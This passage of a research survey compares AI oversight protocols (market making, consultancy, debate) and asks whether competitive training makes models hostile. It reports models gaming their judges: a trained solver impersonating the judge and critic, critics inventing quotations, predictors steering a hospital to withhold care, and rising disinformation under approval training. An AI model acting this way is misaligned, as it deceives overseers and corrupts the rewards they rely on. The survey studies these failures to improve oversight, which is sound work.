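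Another reader asked about questions that take people a very long time to settle, such as whether an educated person in 1690 would have thought liberal democracy was a good idea. People still disagree about parts of the answer. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the market maker would learn to predict whatever the judge thought at that point. Hubinger intended to stop only when the predictions stopped changing, but he could not say how a trained market maker would handle a question that needed far more argument than any it had seen. He said that simply scaling up the methods of the time would probably produce a deceptive model, and he described market making as a good target for training, not a solution to that problem.

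### Experiments that prompt models to trade

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a small demonstration in which openly available language models played both roles. It used no reinforcement learning, and Holmes did not try to measure whether the method works.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. One question was whether a speaker had acted wrongly by using dishwashing liquid to clean the dishes. The same model played both market maker and trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the trader wrote one sentence meant to move the probability as far as possible. This continued until the market maker had given ten judgements or its last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. A run of 0.7, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.45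 would stop after the fourth prediction.

They used five sets of questions. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday dilemmas from online forums, CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge and reasoning, and two parts of the ETHICS collection cover common-sense morality and justice. The table shows the average change in accuracy between a model's first judgement and its last, in percentage points.

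| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS: common sense | ETHICS: justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 points on the justice questions, and the largest Llama model gained 17 on TruthfulQA. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and both of OpenAI's open models got worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones cannot follow the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. The Qwen results mostly fit that pattern, but the largest Llama model's gain on TruthfulQA does not.

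It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the trader. The baseline is the model's first answer, so a model told only to reconsider several times might have improved as well. The stopping rule is also loose enough to affect some answers. Predictions of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.42 would count as settled, although they are still falling and have just crossed the line between yes and no.

Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. But they give no table of results for debate, and they add that debate improved more over its own starting point in some configurations, so this is weak support for preferring one method over the other.

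The experiment does not test Hubinger's incentives. Gho and colleagues prompted the models to play their roles and did not train them with the rewards he described. Their market maker estimated the answer to the question directly, so it had no separate judge whose belief it had to predict. They also told the trader not to make anything up, and their evaluation assumes that both models take part in good faith. The main worry is that the trader will learn to mislead whenever misleading arguments earn more reward, and only training could show whether that happens.

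### Judging each argument in hindsight

A trader in Hubinger's scheme keeps its reward even if a later argument shows that it misled the judge. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) propose rescoring each contribution at the end, using everything the judge has learned by then. They call this the marginal value mechanism and present it as a way to generalise market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts.

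Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a bridge will close this year. One agent reveals that an engineer has found a crack, which raises the buyer's estimate to 40%. A second agent adds that repairs are under way, which lowers it to 20%. These probabilities come from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, which uses a logarithmic score for the buyer's forecast.

- If the buyer pays for the news about the crack as soon as it arrives, it seems to improve the forecast by 0.31 points on average. Revealing both facts at once would seem to be worth only 0.04 points, so the agent has a reason to leave out the repairs.
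- If the buyer waits for both facts, the news about the crack turns out to have made the forecast worse, and the first agent loses 0.05 points. The second agent gains 0.09 for correcting it.

The rewards add up to the total improvement in the forecast, which is not constant, so the agents can all do well together. This also gives them a reason to collude. If the two agents shared their rewards, they would keep quiet about the repairs and divide 0.31 points instead of 0.04. To prevent this, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose setting no limit on the number of agents. A newcomer could then always earn the 0.09 by revealing the repairs, which makes an agreement to collude hard to keep.

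They proved that, at equilibrium, the first agent gives information that no later agent can profitably answer, and the others stay silent. This isn't always the best information. Suppose a true and useful fact has a cheap but misleading rebuttal, and answering the rebuttal would cost 100 times what the fact is worth. The first agent won't reveal the fact, because a second would rebut it and nobody would pay to answer the rebuttal. Shah found a similar problem in Demski's scoring rule. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how much the judge can lose this way, but haven't yet.

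The same paper introduces the Recursive Inspection Protocol for buying information that already exists. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it. An existing solution is to let a language model inspect the information, decide whether to buy it, and forget whatever it doesn't buy. But the model may be missing context that would change its decision. The protocol lets it return to the market for information about the information on offer, then for information about that, down to a fixed depth. The model makes the deepest purchases first and remembers everything it bought when it decides what to buy at the levels above.

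The memory matters because a fact bought for one purpose may be useful for another. In one example, a buyer is choosing between rice and legumes. One seller offers the fact that raw legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. A third fact, that boiling removes the toxins, is offered only to help the buyer judge the first two. A buyer who remembers it after judging them can eat boiled legumes, while one who forgets it would do best to choose rice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that a buyer who doesn't yet know what will be on offer should expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that uses only purchased information. They have built a working server for it, but they recommend the marginal value mechanism for training AI models, because a model's arguments take substantial resources to produce.

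### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Market making relies on a model that predicts a person's beliefs, and such a model could improve its score by changing those beliefs. In the car example, the market maker's penalty could never fall below 0.688, because the judge ended undecided, at 0.45. The minimum penalty would have been 0.325 if the judge had ended at 0.9, and zero if the judge had been certain. A market maker with any influence over the judge would therefore gain by making the judge more certain, whether or not the evidence justified it.

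Researchers call a forecast that influences the outcome it predicts a performative prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, calls a prediction a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is made public. Scoring rules that reward honesty when a forecast has no influence can reward predictions that aren't fixed points when it does.

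Hubinger recognised the danger in a footnote. He wanted a market maker that predicts what the judge would think if the prediction had no effect on the judge. This is hard to reconcile with his complexity results, in which the trader shows the market maker's predictions to the judge as evidence. Those predictions then help determine the beliefs the market maker has to predict.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates how harmful such influence can be with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If a model predicts 90%, the patient gets extra care and the risk falls to 20%, so the prediction is badly wrong. The model scores best by predicting exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and the risk stays at 90%, which is 20 points from the prediction, the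 smallest gap the model can achieve.

The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without, but the model can still influence the decision. The patient's risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Outcomes are easier to predict at 90%, so the model's average logarithmic penalty is 0.33 if the patient gets no extra care and 0.50 if the patient does. The model can get the lower penalty by falsely predicting that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care and never finds out that the prediction was false.

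Hudson's remedy is to make two models compete. Each makes both predictions and receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. The hospital considers only the more favourable prediction for each option. If both models are honest, each scores zero whichever option the hospital chooses, so neither gains by steering it towards the more predictable one. If one model dishonestly predicts a 95% risk of death with extra care while the other honestly predicts 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the honest model gains about 1.9 points while the other loses the same amount.

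Hudson proved that when two or more predictors know the true probabilities, every equilibrium of this game leads the decision-maker to the best option. He also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and so do not require the designer to say which are good, only zero-sum rules achieve this. In a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained with zero-sum scores became more accurate about all the actions. Models trained only on their own accuracy learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable outcomes, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level. Zero-sum training also reduced this steering in models that had already learned it.

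Removing the rivalry therefore has a drawback in market making. A single market maker gains from making the judge more certain, and no rival's score offsets that gain. If two market makers were scored against each other, a more certain judge would raise both accuracy scores equally and benefit neither. The game would be zero-sum again, but each model could win only by predicting better, so the rules would not reward it for attacking the other's character.

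Hudson has pointed out the connection to market making in an online discussion, but his theorems do not cover it. They concern a person who chooses an action and then observes a result in the world, such as whether a patient survives. In market making, the result is the judge's own belief, which a shared prediction might shape directly. If both market makers predicted that the judge would be certain, and their agreement made the judge certain, both predictions would be accurate and neither model would lose points.

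## Consultancy: one AI adviser and no opponent

Consultancy removes the second model that market making uses to supply arguments. A single AI, the consultant, argues for an answer, the judge may question it, and it is rewarded for convincing the judge. Unlike the single provers described earlier, the consultant doesn't have to pass formal checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday use of AI has the same structure, since a person usually asks one model a question and decides whether to accept its answer. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline to measure how much an opponent adds.

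### The rules and the reward

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, and the consultant must defend one of them, chosen at random. The judge and the consultant take turns writing until the judge stops and gives each answer a probability. The consultant's score is log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the judge gives to the consultant's answer. The score is −0.15 if *p* is 90% and −3.32 if *p* is 10%.

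Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers become its reward. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound right even when it is wrong. Consultancy produces this dishonesty deliberately by making the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time.

In open consultancy, the model chooses an answer and argues for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace the name to Fabien Roger, who proposed in 2024 to train a model this way. The model's reward would be an evaluator's estimate of how likely its chosen answer is to be correct. Later experimenters often kept the name but left out the training.

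Consultancy uses only one AI, so there are no opposed payoffs between models. The consultant's incentives can still conflict with the judge's, depending on which answer it defends. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge's score was log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A consultant defending the correct answer therefore has almost the same incentives as the judge, while one defending the wrong answer gains if the judge is mistaken, and no opponent is rewarded for exposing the error.

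Suppose a judge asks whether summers are hot because the Earth's axis is tilted or because the Earth is then closer to the Sun. A good explanation of the tilt would make the judge 70% confident in it, but the common misconception about distance sounds so natural that a good argument for it would make the judge 85% confident. An open consultant trained to convince this judge will argue for distance. An opponent could point out that the northern and southern hemispheres have summer at opposite times of year, but the consultant has no reason to mention it.

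The debates that Michael and colleagues ran for comparison used the same logarithmic scores, so they were not strictly zero-sum. The debaters' scores add up to −2 if the judge ends undecided and −3.47 if the judge ends 90% confident in one side. Each debater would therefore prefer a certain draw to an even chance of winning or losing by that margin. Still, any change in the judge's belief that helped one debater hurt the other.

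### When the judge cannot read the source

The early comparisons used QuALITY, a set of reading questions that Guan and Hou later used to train a prover and an estimator. The experts could read a whole science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Software marked the genuine quotations, so an expert could leave out evidence but couldn't convincingly invent it.

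Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to act as experts and judges, and also tried GPT-4 as the expert. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI experts throughout. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive, rather than training the model to persuade. In all these experiments, the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

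| Study | Experts | Judges | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 54% | 76% |

The second row is the exception because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so and only 74% when it defended the right answer. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge far more often, 40% of the time. In about half of the human consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges of human consultancies would have scored better on average by answering "50–50" at the start, because they took many rounds and were very confident in some of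 their mistakes.

Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the experts' skill. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Choosing the most persuasive version helped consultants more when they defended a wrong answer, perhaps because earlier training had already made the models good at defending right ones. The drop in accuracy is a bad sign for using consultancy to supervise models that keep getting better at argument.

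Questioning the consultant seems a poor substitute for an opponent. In preliminary tests on code, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a model's help. They found that people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People had apparently done well by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

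### Why the baseline is disputed

Debate compares better with consultancy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, because this lowers the judge's accuracy in consultancy. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of a consultant's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If experimenters assign right and wrong answers equally often, the judge is right 57.5% of the time. If the consultant instead chooses its own answers and is right 88% of the time, the same judge is right 86% of the time, despite being no better at spotting mistakes.

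Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared both forms on nine tasks. In some tasks, the judge could not see the article. The others covered mathematics, logic, science or images, and the judge could see everything. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the expert and also one of the four judges, and the other three judges were weaker models. None of the models had been trained to debate. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the answers, but they called this form of consultancy a weak baseline.

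Open consultancy was harder for debate to beat. The consultant's own answer was right on 88% of questions about hidden articles, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. On the hidden articles, judges were more accurate overall with an open consultant than with a debate in which one side defended its own answer. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both protocols, while weaker judges did better with the consultant.

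Overall accuracy doesn't measure how much more often a judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, which matters for training. The judges believed an open consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In the debates, they rejected many more wrong answers but also accepted fewer right ones. Suppose the judge in the earlier example accepts 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when watching a debate. Its overall accuracy falls from 86% to 82%, but the gap between how often it rewards right and wrong answers triples, from 15 points to 45. A model learns from that gap, so the judge would train it better in the debate despite being less accurate overall.

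Even this open consultant was probably less dangerous than a trained one. The experimenters reused the sessions in which the assigned answer happened to match the one the model gave when asked directly, so the model could not choose an answer for its power to convince the judge. A model trained under Roger's rule could also learn to pick whichever answer is most likely to convince the judge.

Direct access to the source is an even stricter comparison. On the hidden-article tasks, judges who could read the article did better than judges who watched a debate about it. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were right 92.5% of the time when they could read the story, against 75.6% with debate. On tasks where nothing was hidden, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate had little or no advantage over a weak judge answering alone. A hidden text is a useful stand-in for material too long for anyone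 to read, but some of debate's advantage comes from retrieving evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

Recchia and colleagues tested open consultancy on people, using questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told 192 participants that the model was usually but not always right. Some participants first read its arguments for both answers, and others started talking with it immediately. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, although it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

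The dispute continued when *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported gains over consultancy. A reader objected in the discussion that the paper's game, in which a critic may agree with the proposer, was an aid for a grader rather than adversarial debate. The reader accepted that open consultancy was in some ways more realistic, but thought that oversight research should test the adversarial case. Assigning the consultant an answer tests how a judge copes with a liar, while comparing debate with open consultancy shows how much an opponent improves on a model that is usually right. For a model that may become deceptive, the most informative figure is how often the judge accepts its wrong answers, which an overall accuracy score hides.

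### Recent comparisons with untrained models

Two recent experiments with human judges favour debate, though both assigned the consultant a wrong answer half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy did the most harm to people who began with mainstream beliefs, talking some of them out of correct answers and reducing their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

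*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The experts knew more than the judges but had no hidden text. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below chance, and guessing at random would have produced more than half the improvement.

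The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after debate, while most of the other models showed no significant gain. The performance of Claude Sonnet 4, the only AI judge also tested with a consultant, fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy and from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate. The experimenters then told Claude to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic.

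| What the judge was told to believe | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A true general belief | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| A false general belief | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

The consultant moved the judge both towards and away from the correct answer, as expected of an adviser who is right half the time. Debate reinforced whichever answer Claude already favoured, perhaps because each transcript contained good arguments for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct. When the experimenters gave it a false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 4% to 20%. An opponent can therefore stop a consultant from misleading a well-informed judge, but whether it corrects a misinformed one depends on the judge.

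Elasky and colleagues made the comparison with open consultancy on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. They scored its verdicts, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one of those gains fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. The critic made no significant difference for the other two pairs, in which it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

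Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing. On programming problems, a second consultant did not have the same effect, because it added advocacy but no independent check. These critics were free to agree with the proposer. Most of the benefit of an opponent here therefore came from a single honest check and did not depend on rewarding anyone for the proposer's defeat.

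An opponent can also make the judge less accurate. In earlier coding experiments, Elasky and Nakasako had two models each defend its own solution. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time if the models argued separately and 11% of the time if they debated. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. The debates changed 21% of the judge's verdicts, and about three quarters of those changes were for the worse, while separate arguments changed under 5%. This problem doesn't arise in the older experiments, which guaranteed that one of the two answers was correct.

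*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative exchange between two consultants who disagree. Without help, the judges answered 11% to 26% of the disputed questions correctly. Cooperation beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Weaker judges benefited most from cooperation, while debate worked better for stronger judges. For one pair of models, judges were most accurate, at 57% to 58%, when they read two independent answers with no interaction. Removing the contest between two advisers therefore need not reduce accuracy, as long as the judge still hears from both.

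### What training does to a consultant

None of the results so far comes from models trained to win, and the reward can affect a model's behavior only if the model has been trained on it. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that early attempts at such training at Anthropic did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found a small effect a year later. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. They trained a consultant in the same way, with no opponent. They retrained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on people's verdicts because the original version agreed with the consultant 72%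 of the time.

Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although the debaters' reward never depended on the true answer. The consultant became more convincing with training, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much from the story as before. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. When the experimenters replaced the judge with an untrained model, the debaters' skill carried over almost perfectly but the consultant's only partly, which suggests that the consultant had learned the weaknesses of one particular judge.

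They also measured how much of debate's advantage came from the exchange itself:

- With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When the judge assessed a consultant for each side separately and averaged the results, accuracy was 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants' speeches together, it was 75%.
- With debate, in which each side could answer the other, it was 77%.

Seven of the nine points separating debate from consultancy therefore required no contact between the two sides. One-round debates, which left no room for rebuttal, were as accurate as two-round debates. Keeping the two sides apart seems to give a designer who wants less zero-sum pressure most of the benefit of debate without any attacks. But the consultants had trained only to convince a judge who heard one side, so the experiment does not show what they would learn if their reward depended on a comparison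 of the two sides.

Kenton and colleagues tried something close to paired consultancy in their 2026 mathematics experiments. They showed the judge two solutions by the same model and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than one that assessed a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. This isn't a direct test of paired consultants, since the two solutions were not arguments for opposite answers. But it does show that letting the judge compare two pieces of work is not enough to stop a model from learning to exploit the judge.

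Their main baseline, in which Alice solved problems with no critic, amounts to open consultancy with the training Roger had in mind. The judge could see the whole problem, so Alice had no hidden information. Her peak accuracy was only about two percentage points lower than with a critic, but she behaved far worse. She began inserting remarks in which she impersonated the judge or Bob, the critic. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

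Comparing peak performance understates the harm of leaving out the critic. Developers can stop training at the peak only if they have the true answers, and then they wouldn't need the judge. However, training with the critic was slower, and only half of it went towards improving Alice's solutions.

At first, the judge's approval favoured honesty, because solving a problem was the easiest way to convince the judge. In one test, the experimenters instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Even without a critic, she learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and she reached about the same peak as before. Later, deception became the easier way to convince the judge.

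The critic was more valuable when the judge was weaker. When the experimenters stopped the judge from reasoning at length, Alice learned to fool it fastest without a critic. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting Alice reply to the critic slowed it further. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic does little for a judge that fails to check the critic's claims. But their models were not learning to exploit the judge, so the version without a critic did not get worse. During training it does get worse, so even an unreliable critic can be better than none.

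*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a similar pattern in a modern version of the 2018 image game. As the agents became more capable, a fixed judge became less accurate with consultancy but stayed about as accurate with debate. Debate barely did better than combining the judge's own verdicts on random parts of the image, so the opponent mostly prevented a loss of accuracy and added little information.

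It is less clear whether the opponent also has to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic, but in Arcadia Alignment's experiments a fixed critic worked about as well as one that improved alongside the proposer. If Arcadia's result holds under real training, developers could use a critic without rewarding it for defeating anyone, and avoid any effect that reward has on a model's character.

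### The cost by type of task

The opponent has helped most on questions about sources the judge cannot read. Removing it lowered human judges' accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the experts were skilled, and AI judges' accuracy by as much as 22. Those figures are for a consultant that is wrong half the time. With one that usually chooses correctly, the loss is much smaller, and accuracy may even rise. Human judges lose a similar amount on disputed facts, though nobody seems to have run that comparison with an open consultant.

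When the judge can see the whole problem, as in code, logic and mathematics, how much the judge loses by having no opponent depends on whether the judge will check what a critic points out and on how long the consultant has trained to be convincing. An untrained consultant may be nearly as good as a debate if the critic is no more capable than the judge. A consultant trained to be convincing gets worse as training continues, so consultancy is a risky way to produce rewards even where it is an adequate way to get advice.

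Researchers have barely begun to compare consultancy with debate on research plans, policy advice and other work with no answer key. Developers most need oversight on these tasks, and a misleading consultant would also be hardest to catch on them. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones there than in mathematics, and a consultant would have a strong incentive to use them.

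## Whether competitive training makes models hostile to opponents

One argument for gentler protocols is that a model rewarded for another's loss will treat others worse outside training. No published study has tested this directly. The nearest experiments suggest that competition can bring out or teach bad habits, but none shows that it makes a model pursue others' losses as an end in itself. Lechner and colleagues recommend exploring cooperative training for a separate reason, which is that opposed debaters can be worse at learning the truth.

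### How spite could arise in training

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as a desire to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, at least in some circumstances. A spiteful agent might want to harm everyone, only those it thinks have wronged it, or only members of some group. An agent that punishes cheats purely to deter cheating is not spiteful. Macé and colleagues worry that agents that value each other's losses will be less averse to destructive conflicts and settle fewer of them. They also expect preferences to last longer than other traits, because agents generally try to protect what they value.

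They describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

- Harming others may be a reliable route to a high score, so training favours a desire to harm them.
- A reputation for spite may pay. Others may give in to an agent that they expect to fight at any cost.
- A model that imitates people may copy their taste for revenge.
- A milder tendency may generalise badly. If a threat of savage punishment always works, for example, the agent never has to carry it out, and so training never discourages the excess.

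The risk that harming an opponent becomes a way to earn reward is clearest in debate. With opposed payoffs, a critic that wanted a high score and a critic that wanted the solver to fail would act identically, so training would reward them equally. Their behaviour would differ only when payoffs are not opposed. For example, given a choice between 0.9 points for both players and 0.8 for itself with 0.1 for the other, the score-seeking critic would take the first option and the spiteful one might take the second. Prover-estimator debate has the same ambiguity because its payoffs are also opposed.

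Despite this ambiguity, models may not learn the spiteful motive, because "convince the judge" may be an easier goal to learn and earlier training in helpfulness may make spite less likely. Macé and colleagues are unsure how far developers can predict a model's eventual goals from its training. If early motives tend to persist, developers would need to prevent spite from the start. Otherwise, the final goals depend on which goals the reward reinforces and which the model learns most easily.

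Making debaters' payoffs less opposed can make a reputation for retaliation more valuable. Two debaters with fully opposed payoffs gain nothing by sparing each other, so neither has much use for a threat. But in the earlier example, where each debater received its own mark out of ten, a debater known to retaliate could pressure the other into staying silent. Macé and colleagues give a similar warning about games like Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who seems less willing to swerve has the advantage.

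### Skill at attack

Competitive training could have three different effects on a model that reviews code. The model could become better at finding bugs and persuading a judge that they matter. It could get into the habit of calling good code defective, even when a user asks for an ordinary review. Or it could come to want the programmer to fail, and give up something of its own to make that happen. Developers want at least the skill at finding bugs. The habit may be easier to correct than the desire for the programmer to fail.

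Some evidence suggests that skills learned through competition transfer to other tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models against themselves in zero-sum games, such as tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, to improve their general reasoning, and *GameSmith* (2026) scales up this kind of training with synthesised games. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), a model that had competed only on mathematics beat the best untrained model in its group by 18 percentage points on one coding test and 33 on another. But competing on coding problems brought no gain on the same coding test, so the improvement may partly come from something other than better reasoning, such as learning to answer in the expected format.

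Social skills seem harder to teach this way. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) studies games in which players have secret roles and must read one another and sway votes. Rewarding models only for winning did not reliably teach them to play well, because it is hard to tell from the final result which remarks helped. The models improved when training also rewarded them for reading and influencing other players. A debate critic gets clearer feedback, since the judge often rules after a single speech. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on verdicts alone, and it learned to invent quotations. They report that Wells and colleagues, in similar experiments, also found critics exploiting the judge with spurious objections. In both cases, the critics did this while playing the game that had rewarded it.

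### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for side effects of training models to win approval. They fine-tuned two open models with 8 billion parameters each to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages and 20 simulated readers chose between them. Training then reinforced the message that most readers preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content before and after training, with these results for that version:

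| Share of messages containing | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

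Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The most striking result was a 189% rise in Qwen's disinformation rate, from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter. The campaign statements come closest to attacks on a rival. In one case, the untrained model praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, and the trained model accused the "radical progressive left" of assaulting the Constitution.

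This experiment is better evidence about the effects of seeking approval than about the effects of having an opponent. The same model wrote both messages, neither message answered the other, and training kept the more popular one. Rewarding each message for its own popularity, as in consultancy, might have had the same effect. El and Zou also looked for harm only in the three kinds of writing they trained models to produce, so their results cannot show whether the habits spread to other kinds.

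### Telling models that the loser will be removed

A prompt can make models hostile without competitive training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models that their discussion was a zero-sum game and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another model then scored their contributions for flattery, boasting, inflammatory language and aggression. On open-ended research questions, the average score rose from 0.25 in an ordinary discussion to 1.15 with the competitive prompt. It rose from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on questions with definite answers.

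Objective comments from a judge after each round reduced the scores on the open-ended tasks to 0.55 and 0.71. A good judge therefore helps, but the behaviour was worst on questions without a checkable answer, where a good judge is hardest to find. The prompt also combined competition with a threat of removal, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Afterwards, Ma and colleagues told each model in one questionnaire that it had won and in another that it had lost. When told they had lost, all four models praised the other participants more than 90% of the time. When told they had won, three did so about 95% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised the others in 60% of its answers. Most of the hostility seems to have been confined to the contest. However, the models had nothing to lose by praising others on a questionnaire, and a prompt does not change a model's weights, so these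 results provide little evidence of how repeatedly rewarding hostile behaviour would affect a model.

Debating models also tend to overrate their own side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 debates and privately estimate their chances of winning. The average estimate was 73% before the models had heard the other side and 83% by the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their confidence still rose to 57%.

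Overconfidence is different from hostility, and human debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chance of winning at 65% on average. But a model that is sure it is winning may be too quick to dismiss a fair objection. Prasad and Nguyen did not train their models, so their study doesn't show whether debate training would strengthen this tendency or correct it. Prover-estimator debate should help correct it in the estimator, which loses points when its probabilities are wrong.

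### How far a bad habit might spread

Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples misbehaves more widely, suggests how a critic's habits might spread. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far test questions were from the training examples in the original model's representations. The trained model's answers tended to be less harmful as this distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If debate training follows the same pattern, false accusations would be most common in tasks that resemble criticism, such as code review and editing, and less common in casual conversation. Even this limited spread would matter, because much of what people want from these models is criticism.

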